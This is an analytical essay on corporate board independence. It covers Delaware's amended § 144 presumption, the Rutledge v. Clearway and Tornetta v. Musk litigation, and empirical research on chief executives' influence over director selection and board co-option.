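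The presumption fits some conflicts better than others. If the conflict involves a controlling stockholder, the board must apply the exchange's criteria again, as though that stockholder were the company. The statute doesn't require this for a chief executive who isn't a controlling stockholder. In a dispute about the chief executive, Okafor would therefore get the presumption based on a finding about her ties to the company rather than to the chief executive. The shareholder could still bring up the house and the building, but would also have to overcome the presumption.

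The Court of Chancery first applied the provision in June 2026, in *Ayers v. Foley*. Shareholders of Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, challenged a $50 million stock grant to its founder and chairman, and the pay the directors had awarded themselves. Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened* explains that Vice Chancellor Lori Will applied the presumption to whether the shareholders could bypass the board, and not only to deals that use § 144's protections. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* (2026), bare allegations of directors' fees, shared board seats, business relationships and minority co-investments in professional sports teams do not rebut the presumption.

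*Ayers* doesn't settle how *Sandys* would come out today, because a small stake in a sports team that someone else runs is a weaker tie than a shared plane. The presumption wouldn't have affected *Marchand*, because Blue Bell had no listed stock. It also didn't protect the directors in *Ayers* from the challenge to their own pay, because they were parties to the pay decision. The judge let part of that challenge go forward.

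### *Rutledge v. Clearway*

Clearway Energy bought an interest in an Idaho wind project from its majority stockholder in April 2024. The agreed price was $107 million and the final price was $117 million, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). A committee of directors approved the deal, and the minority stockholders did not vote. Clearway's board had found the committee's members independent under NYSE standards. The Delaware Court of Chancery's request for a ruling, *Certification of Questions of Law* (2025), lists that finding as undisputed. Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder, sued in May 2025, claiming that Clearway had overpaid and that the new law was unconstitutional.

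Under the court's 2024 decision in *Match Group*, a deal like this escaped the demanding fairness review only if both an independent committee and a majority of the minority stockholders approved it. Every member of the committee had to be independent. Now one approval is enough, and the law protects a committee's decision even if the judge disagrees with the board about whether some members are disinterested, as long as most of the members the judge considers disinterested voted for the deal. Read literally, the law would protect a deal approved by a three-member committee even if the judge found two members conflicted, as long as the third voted for it.

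Rutledge argued that the state constitution guarantees the Court of Chancery its traditional power to remedy breaches of duty, and that the legislature had taken part of that power away. On February 27, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears these claims and decides whether a deal qualifies for protection, and that the legislature has long been able to change which remedies are available. They also upheld applying the law to past deals, except where a suit was already pending by February 17, 2025. They did not decide whether the change was wise or whether Clearway paid a fair price.

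Supporters of the law mostly argue that it makes the rules more predictable. Under the old rules, companies faced expensive litigation even over deals that might turn out to be fair. A board can apply the exchange's list in advance, but it can't know how a judge will view a shared plane. Supporters also worried that companies would incorporate elsewhere. Potter Anderson, a law firm that defended the statute for the state, cites the need to protect Delaware's position and the fees that come with it, which would benefit the state but not obviously shareholders.

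For executive influence, the main objection to the presumption is that it depends on the board's own finding. A chief executive can help choose a director and then sit on the board that declares her independent, and that declaration now makes it harder for a shareholder to show in court that she isn't. The same bill narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, which is where the court in *Beam* had told them to look for evidence. They can still get minutes and directors' questionnaires about their ties, but emails will be harder to get. However, the presumption is rebuttable, and a board that lied about a director's ties would risk trouble with the exchange and the SEC. Open Casebook criticizes even the part of the law that kept both approvals, for deals that take a company private, and calls it a "watered-down version" of the earlier requirements.

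Both sides assume that formal independence is worth something, and the reforms of 2003 gave economists a chance to check.

### Do formally independent boards do better?

Comparing companies with more and fewer independent directors doesn't show whether those directors help. Companies add independent directors after bad results, so their boards could look worse than average even if the new directors helped. Hermalin and Weisbach's 2003 survey found no general relation between the share of outside directors and performance. The new listing rules provided a better test because they forced some companies to change their boards while others already complied.

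*CEO Compensation and Board Structure* (2009), by Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein, compared chief executives' pay before and after the reforms at 865 companies, allowing for size, performance and industry trends. Pay fell by about 17% more at companies that had lacked an independent majority than at those that already had one. The fall was larger where no big outside shareholder sat on the board and where institutional investors held less concentrated stakes. Managerial-power theory predicts this pattern, since the chief executives with the fewest other checks on them had the most to lose from a stricter board.

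Three years later, Katherine Guthrie, Jan Sokolowsky and Kam-Ming Wan re-examined the same sample in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited* (2012). Two of the 865 companies accounted for 74% of the estimated effect, and without them it shrinks from 17 percentage points to roughly 4. Two companies could affect the result this much because the original study used the logarithm of pay, which shows an enormous fall when a chief executive gives up nearly all his pay, whatever his reason. Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan also found that the requirement for independent pay committees *raised* chief executives' pay, especially where shareholders were well placed to monitor the company.

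The reply seems convincing on the 17% figure. It is weaker evidence against managerial-power theory as a whole. The theory is about directors' dependence on the chief executive, and a company could satisfy the rules with new directors he had suggested. The rise in pay also fits Hermalin's argument that stricter boards have to pay executives more. On that view, pay could rise as oversight improved, so it is a poor measure of whether the reforms worked.

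Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied how outside directors affect company performance in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). They used a new requirement for fully independent audit committees, which forced some companies to add outsiders, and sorted companies by how hard they were for an outsider to understand. Their index rated a company as easy to understand if many financial analysts followed it, the analysts agreed with one another, and their forecasts were accurate. Adding outsiders improved profitability and market value at companies that were easy to understand, but worsened performance at those that were hard to understand. Across all companies, the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

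Independence rules select directors with few ties to the company, and people with few ties often know little about it. If the company is easy to understand, these directors can check what management tells them against what is widely known. The harder it is to understand, the harder it is for them to notice what management has left out.

Duchin and colleagues also found that before the reforms, companies that were hard to understand tended to have fewer outside directors. These companies may have sensibly chosen directors who knew the business, or their managers may have found it easier to keep outsiders off the board when nobody else understood the business. Their performance fell after the rules forced them to add outsiders, which favors the first explanation.

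## Tesla's directors in Tornetta v. Musk

When Tesla's board approved a pay plan for Elon Musk in January 2018, it told shareholders that the directors responsible were independent. Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued that June. After a trial, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick concluded in *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024) that five of the six directors who voted for the plan were beholden to Musk or had compromising conflicts, and she cancelled the plan. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored it without deciding whether she was right about the directors.

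Unlike in most disputes over director independence, the directors testified and the judge had their emails and drafts. Her opinion therefore describes in unusual detail how directors who meet a stock exchange's independence rules can behave towards a powerful chief executive.

### The plan

The plan offered Musk only stock options, in 12 blocks. Each block gave him the right to buy 1% of Tesla's shares, as counted in January 2018, at that month's price of $350.02. He would earn a block only if Tesla reached both a target for its total market value and an operating target for either revenue or profit. The first market-value target was $100 billion, about twice what Tesla was then worth, and the rest rose in steps of $50 billion to $650 billion.

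Tesla put the maximum value of Musk's pay plan at $55.8 billion. Allowing for the chance of failure, it estimated that the plan was worth $2.6 billion on the day it was granted. That was about 250 times the median package at similar companies and 33 times the nearest comparable plan, Musk's own from 2012.

### Who set the terms and the timetable

On April 8, 2017, Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the board's compensation committee, texted Musk to ask for a talk about pay, and they spoke the next day. Musk proposed 15 blocks of 1%, one for each $50 billion of growth, which he considered "really crazy". Neither man took notes, and the best evidence of the call is a draft of the proxy statement that Tesla later sent to shareholders. At least four drafts described the call, but the final one left it out.

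Todd Maron, Tesla's general counsel and Musk's former divorce lawyer, had staff modeling the proposal by April 10. In June his team drew up a timetable for the directors to approve a plan within about five weeks. The compensation committee first discussed the subject on June 23, without seeing any terms. Its outside pay consultant asked for more time, and Ehrenpreis refused. On July 6 Maron announced a slower schedule. McCormick inferred that Musk had either asked for the delay or stopped pushing.

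The committee first saw terms on July 7. The consultant's slides mentioned smaller awards but gave a value only for Musk's. An August 1 slide included the question of whether Musk needed more pay at all, given the shares he already owned, but McCormick found no evidence that any director discussed it. The agenda for a September 8 call with Musk listed as a topic whether he should commit to spending a certain amount of time at Tesla, but nobody raised it. Musk testified that the idea would have been "silly".

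Work had nearly stopped by then because Musk was struggling to get the Model 3 car into production. He restarted work on November 9 by asking for an extra 10% of the company, which he meant to be a smaller request. He wanted the percentage measured on a fully diluted basis, which counts the shares that would exist if everyone used their options. Tesla's lawyers worked out that this came to 29 million shares, more than the 25 million he had first asked for. On December 1 he cut the request to 20.9 million, which he described at trial as "me negotiating against myself".

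Between December 8 and 12, the committee met twice and the board met once, and the directors settled on 12 blocks. Ehrenpreis testified that this was a counteroffer, since 12 blocks required $100 billion more growth than 10 for about the same number of shares. McCormick found no evidence from the time to support him. The directors preferred to count only issued shares, and 10% of the fully diluted total equaled about 12% of the issued shares. The board approved the plan on January 21, 2018, and shareholders approved it on March 21 with 73% of the votes cast, excluding those of Musk and his brother Kimbal.

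The plan barred Musk from selling shares for five years after he exercised the options, a term that bears on Bebchuk and Fried's idea of camouflage. In July a Tesla lawyer passed on a question from Ehrenpreis about "creative options" for reducing the value the company would have to report. One was to lengthen the ban, and in December this lowered the estimate from $2.66 billion to $2.38 billion. The ban did restrict Musk, so it was not a sham, but according to the emails its purpose was to reduce the reported value.

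### The six directors who voted

Tesla had nine directors. Musk and his brother Kimbal stayed out of the vote on Musk's pay plan, and Steve Jurvetson was on leave. Tesla's shares trade on Nasdaq, which lists ties that disqualify a director from counting as independent. The list covers a director's dealings with the company but not with its chief executive. Kimbal is disqualified because he is the brother of an executive officer. On the facts in McCormick's opinion, the six directors who voted all seem to qualify as independent under the list.

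**Antonio Gracias** had known Musk for about two decades and held over $1 billion in companies Musk controlled, which he agreed was "dynastic or generational wealth". Musk had put millions into Gracias's investment firm, and Gracias had once lent Musk $1 million and could not remember whether he charged interest. Their families spent holidays together. McCormick held that the business ties and the friendship were each enough to make him not independent. Neither is on Nasdaq's list of disqualifying relationships, unless Tesla was paying his firm substantial fees. Tesla's proxy statement called him the "Lead Independent Director".

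**Ehrenpreis** was a venture capitalist with at least $75 million in Musk's other companies. He had been on the board since 2007 and chaired both the compensation and nominating committees since 2009. He agreed that his relationship with the Musk brothers had significantly influenced his career. McCormick thought it was debatable whether these ties made him beholden to Musk in general, but found that his conduct in 2017 showed he was beholden on Musk's pay package.

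**Robyn Denholm** had no personal relationship with Musk, and another director, Brad Buss, had recruited her. But Tesla had paid her about $17 million over four years as a director, while her main job paid around $3 million a year. In 2021 and 2022 she sold some of her Tesla options for $280 million, which she called "life-changing". Nasdaq's pay limit for independent directors excludes board fees, so her $17 million doesn't count toward it.

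**Buss**, a retired finance executive, was not a friend of Musk's either. About 44% of his net worth came from Tesla and SolarCity, a solar-panel company that Musk chaired and Tesla bought in 2016. Buss is the hardest director to classify under Nasdaq's list because he was SolarCity's finance chief until February 2016. But he left before Tesla bought the company, so the three-year bar on former employees probably doesn't apply.

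McCormick said that ordinary directors' fees don't compromise a director's independence, though outsized ones can. Tornetta had not argued that Musk set the fees to buy loyalty, so McCormick treated them as background to how Denholm and Buss behaved. The committee had made both "optional" attendees of the working group that designed the plan, and left the work to Ehrenpreis and Gracias, the two members with closer ties to Musk.

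**James Murdoch**, who ran the media company 21st Century Fox, had taken family vacations with Musk before joining Tesla's board. On one of them, Musk asked Kimbal to help him decide whether to make Murdoch a director. Gracias and Musk then invited him. McCormick found that Murdoch was not independent because of the friendship. He had joined only in 2017 and earned $35,000 in cash as a director over two years, so money from Tesla can't explain his vote.

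**Linda Johnson Rice** was a magazine publisher who joined the board on the recommendation of Gracias, a friend. Tornetta conceded that she had no compromising ties to Musk, and she voted for the plan like everyone else.

The ties alone therefore disqualified only Gracias and Murdoch. For Ehrenpreis, Denholm and Buss, the judge relied on how they negotiated. This was sensible at trial because conduct is better evidence of loyalty than shared vacations are, but it makes the finding harder to use as a test, since a board could not have known in advance that Denholm would fail it.

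### Control with a fifth of the votes

A shareholder with most of a company's votes controls it. Delaware judges can also find that a smaller shareholder controls the company in practice, or controlled one particular transaction. McCormick decided only that Musk controlled this transaction.

Musk's 21.9% stake gave him a substantial advantage in an ordinary shareholder vote. Using assumptions from an earlier case, the court calculated that he would win if about one in three of the other shares voted with him, while an opponent would need about 71% of them. But Tesla did not count his shares in the 2018 vote on his pay, so the stake mattered mainly for his standing with the directors.

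McCormick gave more weight to Musk's position. Musk was chief executive, chairman and founder, approved all financial plans, and hired and fired the senior managers. He had also ignored the board on occasion. In 2021 he gave himself the title "Technoking", and after he bought Twitter in 2022 he asked about 50 Tesla engineers to help him evaluate its engineering team. Both events came years after the vote, so they are better evidence of how the relationship developed than of what the directors felt in 2017.

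McCormick also borrowed the term "superstar CEO" from two law professors. If directors believe that nobody else could do the chief executive's job, even independent ones will hesitate to refuse him. In Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, a similar chief executive gains influence because the board wants to keep him. This case differs because, in McCormick's account, Musk was not threatening to leave. He said publicly in May 2017 that he intended to be involved with Tesla for the rest of his life, and he testified that he would have stayed even if shareholders had rejected the plan.

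Chancellor McCormick's strongest evidence was the process by which the board approved Musk's pay plan. Musk changed the timing or the terms just before six of the ten meetings at which directors discussed the plan, and his proposals were the only ones they seriously considered. Ehrenpreis testified that he and Musk "were not on different sides of things", and Maron called the process cooperative. Judges call this a controlled mindset, in which directors try to reach the result the other party wants instead of bargaining.

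Because Musk controlled the transaction, the directors had to prove that it was entirely fair. A fully informed shareholder vote would have moved that burden to Tornetta, but the shareholders were not fully informed. Tesla's proxy statement called the committee's members independent without mentioning their ties to Musk, and it omitted the April call. It also described the operating targets as very difficult, although Tesla's internal projections from December 2017 showed the company reaching 11 of the 16 by 2020.

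### The defense of the directors

The directors could point out that Musk never set their fees, that two of the four committee members had no friendship with him, and that the one director with no ties to him voted the same way as the rest. Everyone at the top of Tesla had reason to think the company depended on him. In early 2017 investors had bet against about 20% of its shares. The directors' good relations with Musk and the wealth they had gained from Tesla's success also gave them a reason to want the plan to work. Gracias was Tesla's third-largest individual investor as of 2017, so every option Musk received diluted Gracias's holding.

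Directors who honestly believed in the plan would also have cooperated. Tesla would pay nothing unless its value doubled, and an outside valuation put the chance of reaching the first market-value target at about 46% and of each target from the sixth onward at under 10%. A committee that thought these terms were a good deal for Tesla would have had little to negotiate. On this view, McCormick mistook the directors' agreement with the plan for submission to Musk.

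She was also wary of some of the evidence against Musk. She found that Ehrenpreis had started the discussions because the 2012 plan was nearly complete, and that Musk had not used his public remarks to pressure the board.

Shareholders approved the plan by a wide margin even though the two main firms that advise investors on voting opposed it. One of them, ISS, called the value of the award "staggering". According to an internal ISS email, the firm had avoided going too deep into one argument because making it would amount to calling the board "not strong enough to stand up to Musk".

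This defense explains why the committee didn't haggle over the number of shares better than it explains why it didn't ask about Musk's time. The committee's stated aim was to keep Musk fully engaged in Tesla, yet it never proposed that he spend any particular amount of time there. Maron testified that asking would have been "like saying goodbye to Elon". Maron may have been right that Musk would have turned his attention to SpaceX, his rocket company, but directors who thought so had more reason to find out how much of his time the plan would secure. The plan they approved didn't even require Musk to remain chief executive, because he could earn the options as executive chairman and chief product officer.

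### A second vote and an appeal

On February 10, 2024, eleven days after the ruling, Tesla's board formed a committee of two directors to consider Musk's proposal to move the company's incorporation from Delaware to Texas. One of them, Joe Gebbia, stepped down over concerns about his independence, leaving Kathleen Wilson-Thompson as the only member. She recommended both the move and a new shareholder vote on the 2018 plan. The proxy statement included McCormick's full opinion, and on June 13, 2024, holders of a majority of the disinterested shares voted for the plan.

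The 2024 vote addresses the complaint that shareholders did not know about the directors' ties. It is weaker evidence about the directors in 2018, because shareholders in 2024 faced a different decision. Musk had already met the targets, and Tesla warned in the proxy statement that a replacement plan could lead to an accounting charge of over $25 billion.

McCormick refused to change her decision. She ruled that a company can't use a vote taken after trial to reverse the result, and that the new proxy statement was also misleading. She also awarded Tornetta's lawyers $345 million, according to Young Conaway's *Delaware Corporate Law Update End of Year 2024* (2025).

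On December 19, 2025, the five justices of the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025). Cancelling a contract, which lawyers call rescission, must put both sides back where they started, and nobody could return six years of work to Musk. McCormick had reasoned that the rise in value of Musk's existing shares rewarded him well enough. The justices answered that Tesla had not given him those shares in exchange for this work. She had also blamed the defendants for not suggesting a smaller, fair plan, but Tornetta had to prove he was entitled to some remedy, and he had asked only for rescission. He got $1, and his lawyers got a smaller fee based on the work they had done.

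### What stands as law

Musk's lawyers had given the justices three alternative grounds for ruling in his favor: that the fairness standard should not have applied, that rescission was the wrong remedy, or that the 2024 vote had settled the matter. The justices wrote that they had "varying views on the liability determination" and chose the second, narrower ground. As Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) notes, they did not decide whether the plan was fair or whether the later vote had ratified it.

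The 2018 plan is therefore valid, and the rulings on rescission and the burden of proof bind Delaware's lower courts. The Supreme Court neither approved nor overturned McCormick's findings that Musk controlled the transaction, that the directors were not independent of him, that the proxy statement misled shareholders and that the plan was unfair. Courts award nominal damages, here $1, to record that a defendant did wrong, so the judgment that Musk and the directors breached their duties still holds between these parties. Other judges may follow McCormick's reasoning but do not have to.

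Tornetta argued separately that the fairness standard applied because half the directors who approved the plan lacked independence. McCormick did not rule on this argument because Tornetta had already won on control. Her conclusions about individual directors support her finding that Musk controlled the deal, but they are not a ruling that the board lacked an independent majority.

### Tesla's board since the vote

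Later in 2018 Musk settled SEC fraud charges over a tweet about Tesla. He gave up the chairmanship, and Tesla agreed to add two independent directors. Kimbal proposed Denholm as the new chair. She declined at first but accepted after Musk asked her to reconsider. One of the two new directors was Larry Ellison of Oracle, who had recently told analysts that he and Musk were very close friends.

Buss, Johnson Rice, Gracias and Jurvetson have since left the board. At the annual meeting in November 2025, Denholm was still the chair, and Ehrenpreis, Murdoch and Kimbal Musk were still directors.

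Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in June 2024, and Texas law allows companies to restrict shareholder suits more tightly. In August 2025, with the appeal undecided, the board granted Musk 96 million shares, which he would lose if the courts restored the 2018 options. It then proposed an award of about 424 million shares, divided into 12 blocks like the 2018 options, with market-value targets from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion. Denholm and Wilson-Thompson made up the committee that negotiated it.

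Shareholders approved the larger award on November 6, 2025, with over 75% of the votes. That figure isn't comparable with the 73% of 2018, because this time Musk could vote his own shares. The award addresses one gap that McCormick noted, the lack of any plan for replacing Musk, by requiring him to help develop one to earn the last two blocks.

### The same facts under the 2025 amendment

Senate Bill 21 did not apply to Tornetta's suit, which was already pending, and Tesla is no longer a Delaware company. But a Delaware company with the same board and the same plan would now be in a much stronger position to defend such a suit.

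Under the amended § 144, Musk would not be a controlling stockholder. Someone with less than a majority of the votes, and no right to choose most of the directors, needs both managerial power and at least a third of the votes to qualify. With 21.9%, Musk would fall short, however much he dominated the board. The plan would count as a deal with an interested officer, and approval by a majority of the disinterested directors would be enough to protect it.

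The court would also presume that all six voting directors were disinterested if the board had found them independent under Nasdaq's rules. Tornetta could probably rebut that presumption for Gracias, and perhaps for Murdoch and Ehrenpreis. He would have more trouble with Denholm and Buss, because the statutory test concerns a director's interests and relationships, and McCormick relied mainly on how they behaved. Together with Johnson Rice, they would make a disinterested majority even if the other three did not count. If most of the nine-member board were then conflicted, the law would also require approval by a committee whose members the board had declared disinterested.

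The shareholder would have to attack the approval itself. The directors must act in good faith and without gross negligence, and they must know the material facts, including the executive's role in starting and negotiating the deal. The April call could matter because Ehrenpreis and Musk had already discussed terms before the committee's first meeting on the plan, where the committee saw none. McCormick called the original five-week timetable reckless, but the board took nine months, so gross negligence would be hard to prove.

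## Chief executives and the choice of new directors

Most of the directors who approved Musk's pay at Tesla were his friends or had fortunes tied to his companies. A chief executive can also influence a board through people with no such link. Suppose a nominating committee is choosing between two retired bankers who have never met the chief executive. She has coffee with each and tells the committee's chair that she got on better with the first, and he gets the seat. He would pass the NYSE's independence tests, and a Delaware judge would find no relationship to worry about, even though he would not be a director if she had preferred the other banker.

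Influence over selection is a chief executive's effect on which qualified candidates get board seats. A tie is a relationship with the company or its executives, such as a job, a contract or a friendship. A director can have a tie without owing the chief executive the seat. For example, a hedge fund might force a company to accept a director who turns out to be an old friend of the chief executive.

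A chief executive's influence over the choice of directors could weaken oversight in two ways. A director who is grateful to her, or who wants her support to keep his seat, goes easier on her than he otherwise would. She may also have preferred a candidate who is lenient with everybody, and he would be lenient with her even if he didn't know she had favored him.

### Chief executives on the nominating committee

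Before the exchanges required independent nominating committees, many chief executives sat on the committee and some companies had none, so one kind of influence was easy to see from outside. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, used US data from 1994 to 1996 to compare appointments at these companies with those made by a committee that excluded the chief executive. Companies where the chief executive was involved appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" ones, who were not employees but had conflicts of interest.

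Share prices also reacted significantly less favorably to a new *independent* director when the chief executive had been involved in the selection. These directors had no conflicts of interest that would explain the difference, so investors may have thought less of the people or of how the company had picked them. In the working-paper version, Shivdasani and Yermack also reported that independent directors who joined these boards were more likely to sit on many other boards, a practice that activist investors dislike.

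The comparison can't show that removing the chief executive from the committee would have produced better directors. Companies chose whether to have a committee and who sat on it, and a chief executive powerful enough to get a seat probably had other ways to influence the board.

Shivdasani and Yermack's measure stopped being useful after the listing reforms. The share of companies with the chief executive on the nominating committee, or with no such committee, fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010, according to *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014).

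### Influence without a committee seat

The simplest way left for a chief executive to influence the choice is to suggest a candidate. The committee still has to approve that person, but it is now considering someone she chose, and if it turns the candidate down, it has to tell her.

Chief executives can also influence the choice through search firms. The committee hires the firm, but the firm wants to keep the company as a client, including for executive searches, where management may have more say. A chief executive who tells the firm that the board needs "someone who has run a large business and will fit in with the team" has ruled out many people before the committee sees a list.

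It is hard to object to chief executives interviewing board candidates. A good candidate will want to meet the chief executive before accepting, and a committee that forbade this would lose people. But the chief executive will also form an opinion of the candidate, and the committee will probably ask for it.

An informal veto leaves the least evidence. It may not require a conversation, since committee members can guess whom the chief executive would dislike and avoid proposing them.

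A chief executive's role in choosing directors is occasionally visible. In 2011 the nominating committee of Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker, let the company's new chief executive, Léo Apotheker, join a special group searching for directors. The group chose four people with professional ties to him, and investors and the firms that advise them on voting heavily criticized the board, according to Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025), in *Searching for Directors*.

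A chief executive's influence can also extend to later appointments. A director the chief executive suggested in 2015 may suggest a colleague in 2019, and the company would truthfully report that an independent director recommended her.

### Disclosing who recommended a nominee

Since 2003, an SEC rule has required companies to disclose what kind of person recommended each new board nominee. The rule (Item 407(c)(2)(vii) in the eCFR) exempts nominees who are executives or who are standing for re-election. If a company pays anyone to find or evaluate candidates, it must also disclose what they did.

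The SEC first proposed that companies identify the specific person who made the recommendation. Commenters objected that this could have a "chilling effect on the search process", so the final rule requires companies to disclose only the person's category. The SEC also tried to cover indirect recommendations. If a chief executive asks a search firm to evaluate someone and the firm then recommends that person to the committee, the company should list both the firm and the chief executive.

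Ferri and colleagues looked for these disclosures in the proxy statements of companies that added 20,746 new independent directors between 2010 and 2019. They found a source for only 5,590 directors, or 26.9%, and 59.1% of the companies never disclosed one. For about 1,500 directors, the company said only that the nominating committee had recommended the person, which is true of nearly every nominee.

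Companies have little reason to comply. The SEC sent only about a dozen letters on the subject in those ten years, and a company that gets one merely has to correct its disclosure. Practitioners told the researchers that most institutional investors don't know the rule exists.

Most of the missing disclosures are probably oversights, since small companies were the most likely never to disclose who recommended a new director. But among companies that disclosed the source for some directors and not others, the source was 5.7 percentage points more likely to be missing when the new director had a direct connection to the chief executive. The published figures therefore probably understate how often chief executives recommend directors.

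| | Search firm | Independent directors | Chief executive or other executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new directors with a disclosed source | 42% | 29% | 20% |
| Women | 38% | 30% | 24% |
| Directly connected to someone on the board | 26% | 42% | 30% |
| Of those, connected to the chief executive | 70% | 49% | 84% |
| Over 20% of votes against them in at least one later election | 8% | 14% | 20% |

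Shareholders and other sources made the remaining recommendations, and a few directors had more than one source. Only 20 of the 5,590 directors had both a search firm and the chief executive as sources. Either chief executives rarely suggest people to search firms, or companies rarely report it when they do.

Ferri and colleagues conclude that chief executives use their influence to bring in loyal directors. They point to the 84% in the table, and to the fact that the chief executive also chaired the board in 53% of the cases where management made the recommendation, against 40–42% where independent directors or search firms did. The 84% is less striking given that only 30% of management's candidates had any direct connection to the board. About 25% of all management's candidates therefore had one to the chief executive, compared with about 21% of the independent directors' candidates and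 18% of the search firms'. The data don't record friendships, though, so some of the other three in four management candidates may have known the chief executive well.

The voting results help to show whether these directors are lenient out of gratitude or by temperament. Shareholders tend to vote against directors who side with management on questions that shareholders care about. Some of these directors had already served on other boards, where the three groups had drawn almost identical opposition. If chief executives were picking people who were lenient everywhere, their candidates should have drawn more opposition there too. The difference appeared only after the candidates joined the board of the chief executive who had recommended them, which suggests gratitude.

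But nearly half of management's candidates were joining their first board, so nobody can run this check on them. Shareholders may also have been voting against the company rather than the director, since companies with powerful chief executives draw more opposition. When the researchers allowed for company characteristics, search firms' candidates still received less opposition than the others, but the gap between management's candidates and those of the independent directors was less clear.

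Investors didn't seem to think that chief executives find exceptional people. Over the three days around an announcement, the share price rose by an average of 0.19% relative to the market when the new director came from a search firm. It did not move detectably for the other two sources. The announcements didn't give the source, so investors were judging the person. The search-firm result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for company characteristics.

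### Analysts who join the board

Few directors' opinions of a company are public before they join its board, but stock analysts publish theirs as forecasts and recommendations. *Hiring Cheerleaders*, by Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy, studies analysts who became directors of companies they had covered. These analysts had been unusually favorable to the company, and their records as analysts were worse than their peers'. Hasan and Miah (2025), in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, summarize the finding as chief executives favoring incompetent "cheerleaders" to meet less resistance.

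This is evidence of the directors' temperament, or at least of opinions they held beforehand. An analyst who admires a company is more likely to accept a seat on its board, so the pattern could partly reflect which analysts accepted, though that wouldn't explain why the new directors had been worse analysts. Former analysts are a small fraction of directors, and boards may choose other people differently.

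### Co-option

Since companies so rarely say who recommended a director, most researchers use a measure that needs only dates. Coles and colleagues call a director co-opted if he or she joined the board after the current chief executive took office, and define three measures:

- Co-option = number of co-opted directors ÷ number of directors
- Tenure-weighted co-option = total years served by co-opted directors ÷ total years served by all directors
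- Non-co-opted independence = number of independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office ÷ number of directors

All three run from 0 to 1. The tenure-weighted version assumes that directors gain influence the longer they serve. (The word also has an older meaning, which Hasan and Miah mix with this one: a board co-opts a director when it fills a seat between annual meetings.)

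A nine-seat board might have four co-opted directors who have served 3, 3, 2 and 1 years and five others who have served 10, 9, 8, 7 and 7 years. Co-option is 4/9, or 0.44. The co-opted directors account for 9 of the board's 50 years of service, so tenure-weighted co-option is 9/50, or 0.18. If two of the five longer-serving directors are executives and everyone else is independent, ordinary independence is 7/9, or 0.78, and non-co-opted independence is 3/9, or 0.33.

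Three years later, the two longest-serving directors, both independent, have retired, and two independent newcomers with a year's service each have replaced them. Co-option is now 6/9, or 0.67, and tenure-weighted co-option is 23/54, or 0.43. Non-co-opted independence has dropped to 1/9, or 0.11. Ordinary independence is still 0.78, so a shareholder who followed only that figure would see no change.

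Coles and colleagues calculated these measures for S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, about 18,000 company-years. Average co-option was 0.47, and the tenure-weighted average was 0.31. Independent directors held 69% of seats on average, but those who were not co-opted held only 35%, so about half of the independent directors had joined under the chief executive they were supposed to oversee.

### Dismissal, pay and investment

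The researchers compared each company with itself in other years, allowing for its size, the chief executive's tenure, board independence and several other measures of governance. For dismissals, they used the board that would have made the decision, so if a chief executive left in February and the annual meeting was in March, they used the previous year's board.

Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs after their company's shares do badly. Economists call the strength of this relation turnover-performance sensitivity, and it was lower at companies with more co-opted boards. The estimates imply that a share return 50 percentage points below the market's multiplies the odds of dismissal by about 2.9 if no directors are co-opted, by 1.8 at the average level of co-option, and by only 1.07 if all of them are. The researchers calculate that a rise in co-option of one standard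 deviation (0.32) from the average cuts the sensitivity by almost two-thirds. The share of independent directors made no significant difference to the sensitivity.

Pay rose by about 7%, or $345,380 a year, for the same increase in co-option. Co-option did not make pay depend more on the share price, and if anything made it depend less, so the higher pay does not seem to be a reward for taking more risk. Spending on buildings and equipment rose by about 3%, but this result disappears when the researchers compare companies within an industry instead of comparing each company with itself. It is also unclear whether the extra spending was wasteful.

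The researchers then split the co-opted directors by whether they counted as independent. On boards with more co-opted independent directors, CEO turnover was less sensitive to performance and CEO pay was higher, much like on co-opted boards in general, while the opposite was true of boards with more non-co-opted independent directors. This could explain why studies that group all independent directors together have found so little.

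The dismissal result has a serious weakness. Companies seldom admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues treated any departure before age 60 as forced. Their measure therefore includes chief executives who left at 57 for a better job and omits those who were fired at 61.

In the regression, departures before 60 also become more likely as co-option rises, regardless of how the shares have done. Some of this is probably mechanical, because co-option tends to peak just before a chief executive leaves. But many of the departures from highly co-opted boards may have been voluntary. Voluntary departures would have little to do with bad returns, so they could make these boards look reluctant to fire chief executives even if they weren't. The pay result doesn't depend on the age cutoff, so it is more reliable than the departure result.

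### The test around the listing reforms

Perhaps something else, such as an unusually able chief executive, produces both a co-opted board and high pay. To address this, the researchers used the 2002 exchange rules requiring a majority of independent directors. Companies without a majority added independent directors. These new directors all joined under the current chief executive, so the rules raised co-option at these companies for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's ability or pay.

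The reforms also changed other things, including committees and press attention, so the researchers estimated the relation between co-option and pay separately for companies that already complied and companies that had to add directors, before and after 2002. The change at the companies that already complied shows the reforms' other effects. Subtracting it from the relation found after 2002 at the companies that had to add directors should isolate the effect of co-option.

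The estimated effect on pay was 0.84, against 0.23 in the ordinary comparison, and was statistically strong. The effect on dismissals was also larger than before but only weakly significant, and the effect on investment was no longer significant.

This is the best evidence that co-option itself matters, but the pay estimate is suspiciously large. Because the researchers used the logarithm of pay, an estimate of 0.84 means that pay would be about 2.3 times as high with a fully co-opted board as with no co-opted directors. The method also assumes that the reforms' other effects were the same at both groups of companies, but those effects were probably larger at the companies that had to rebuild their boards.

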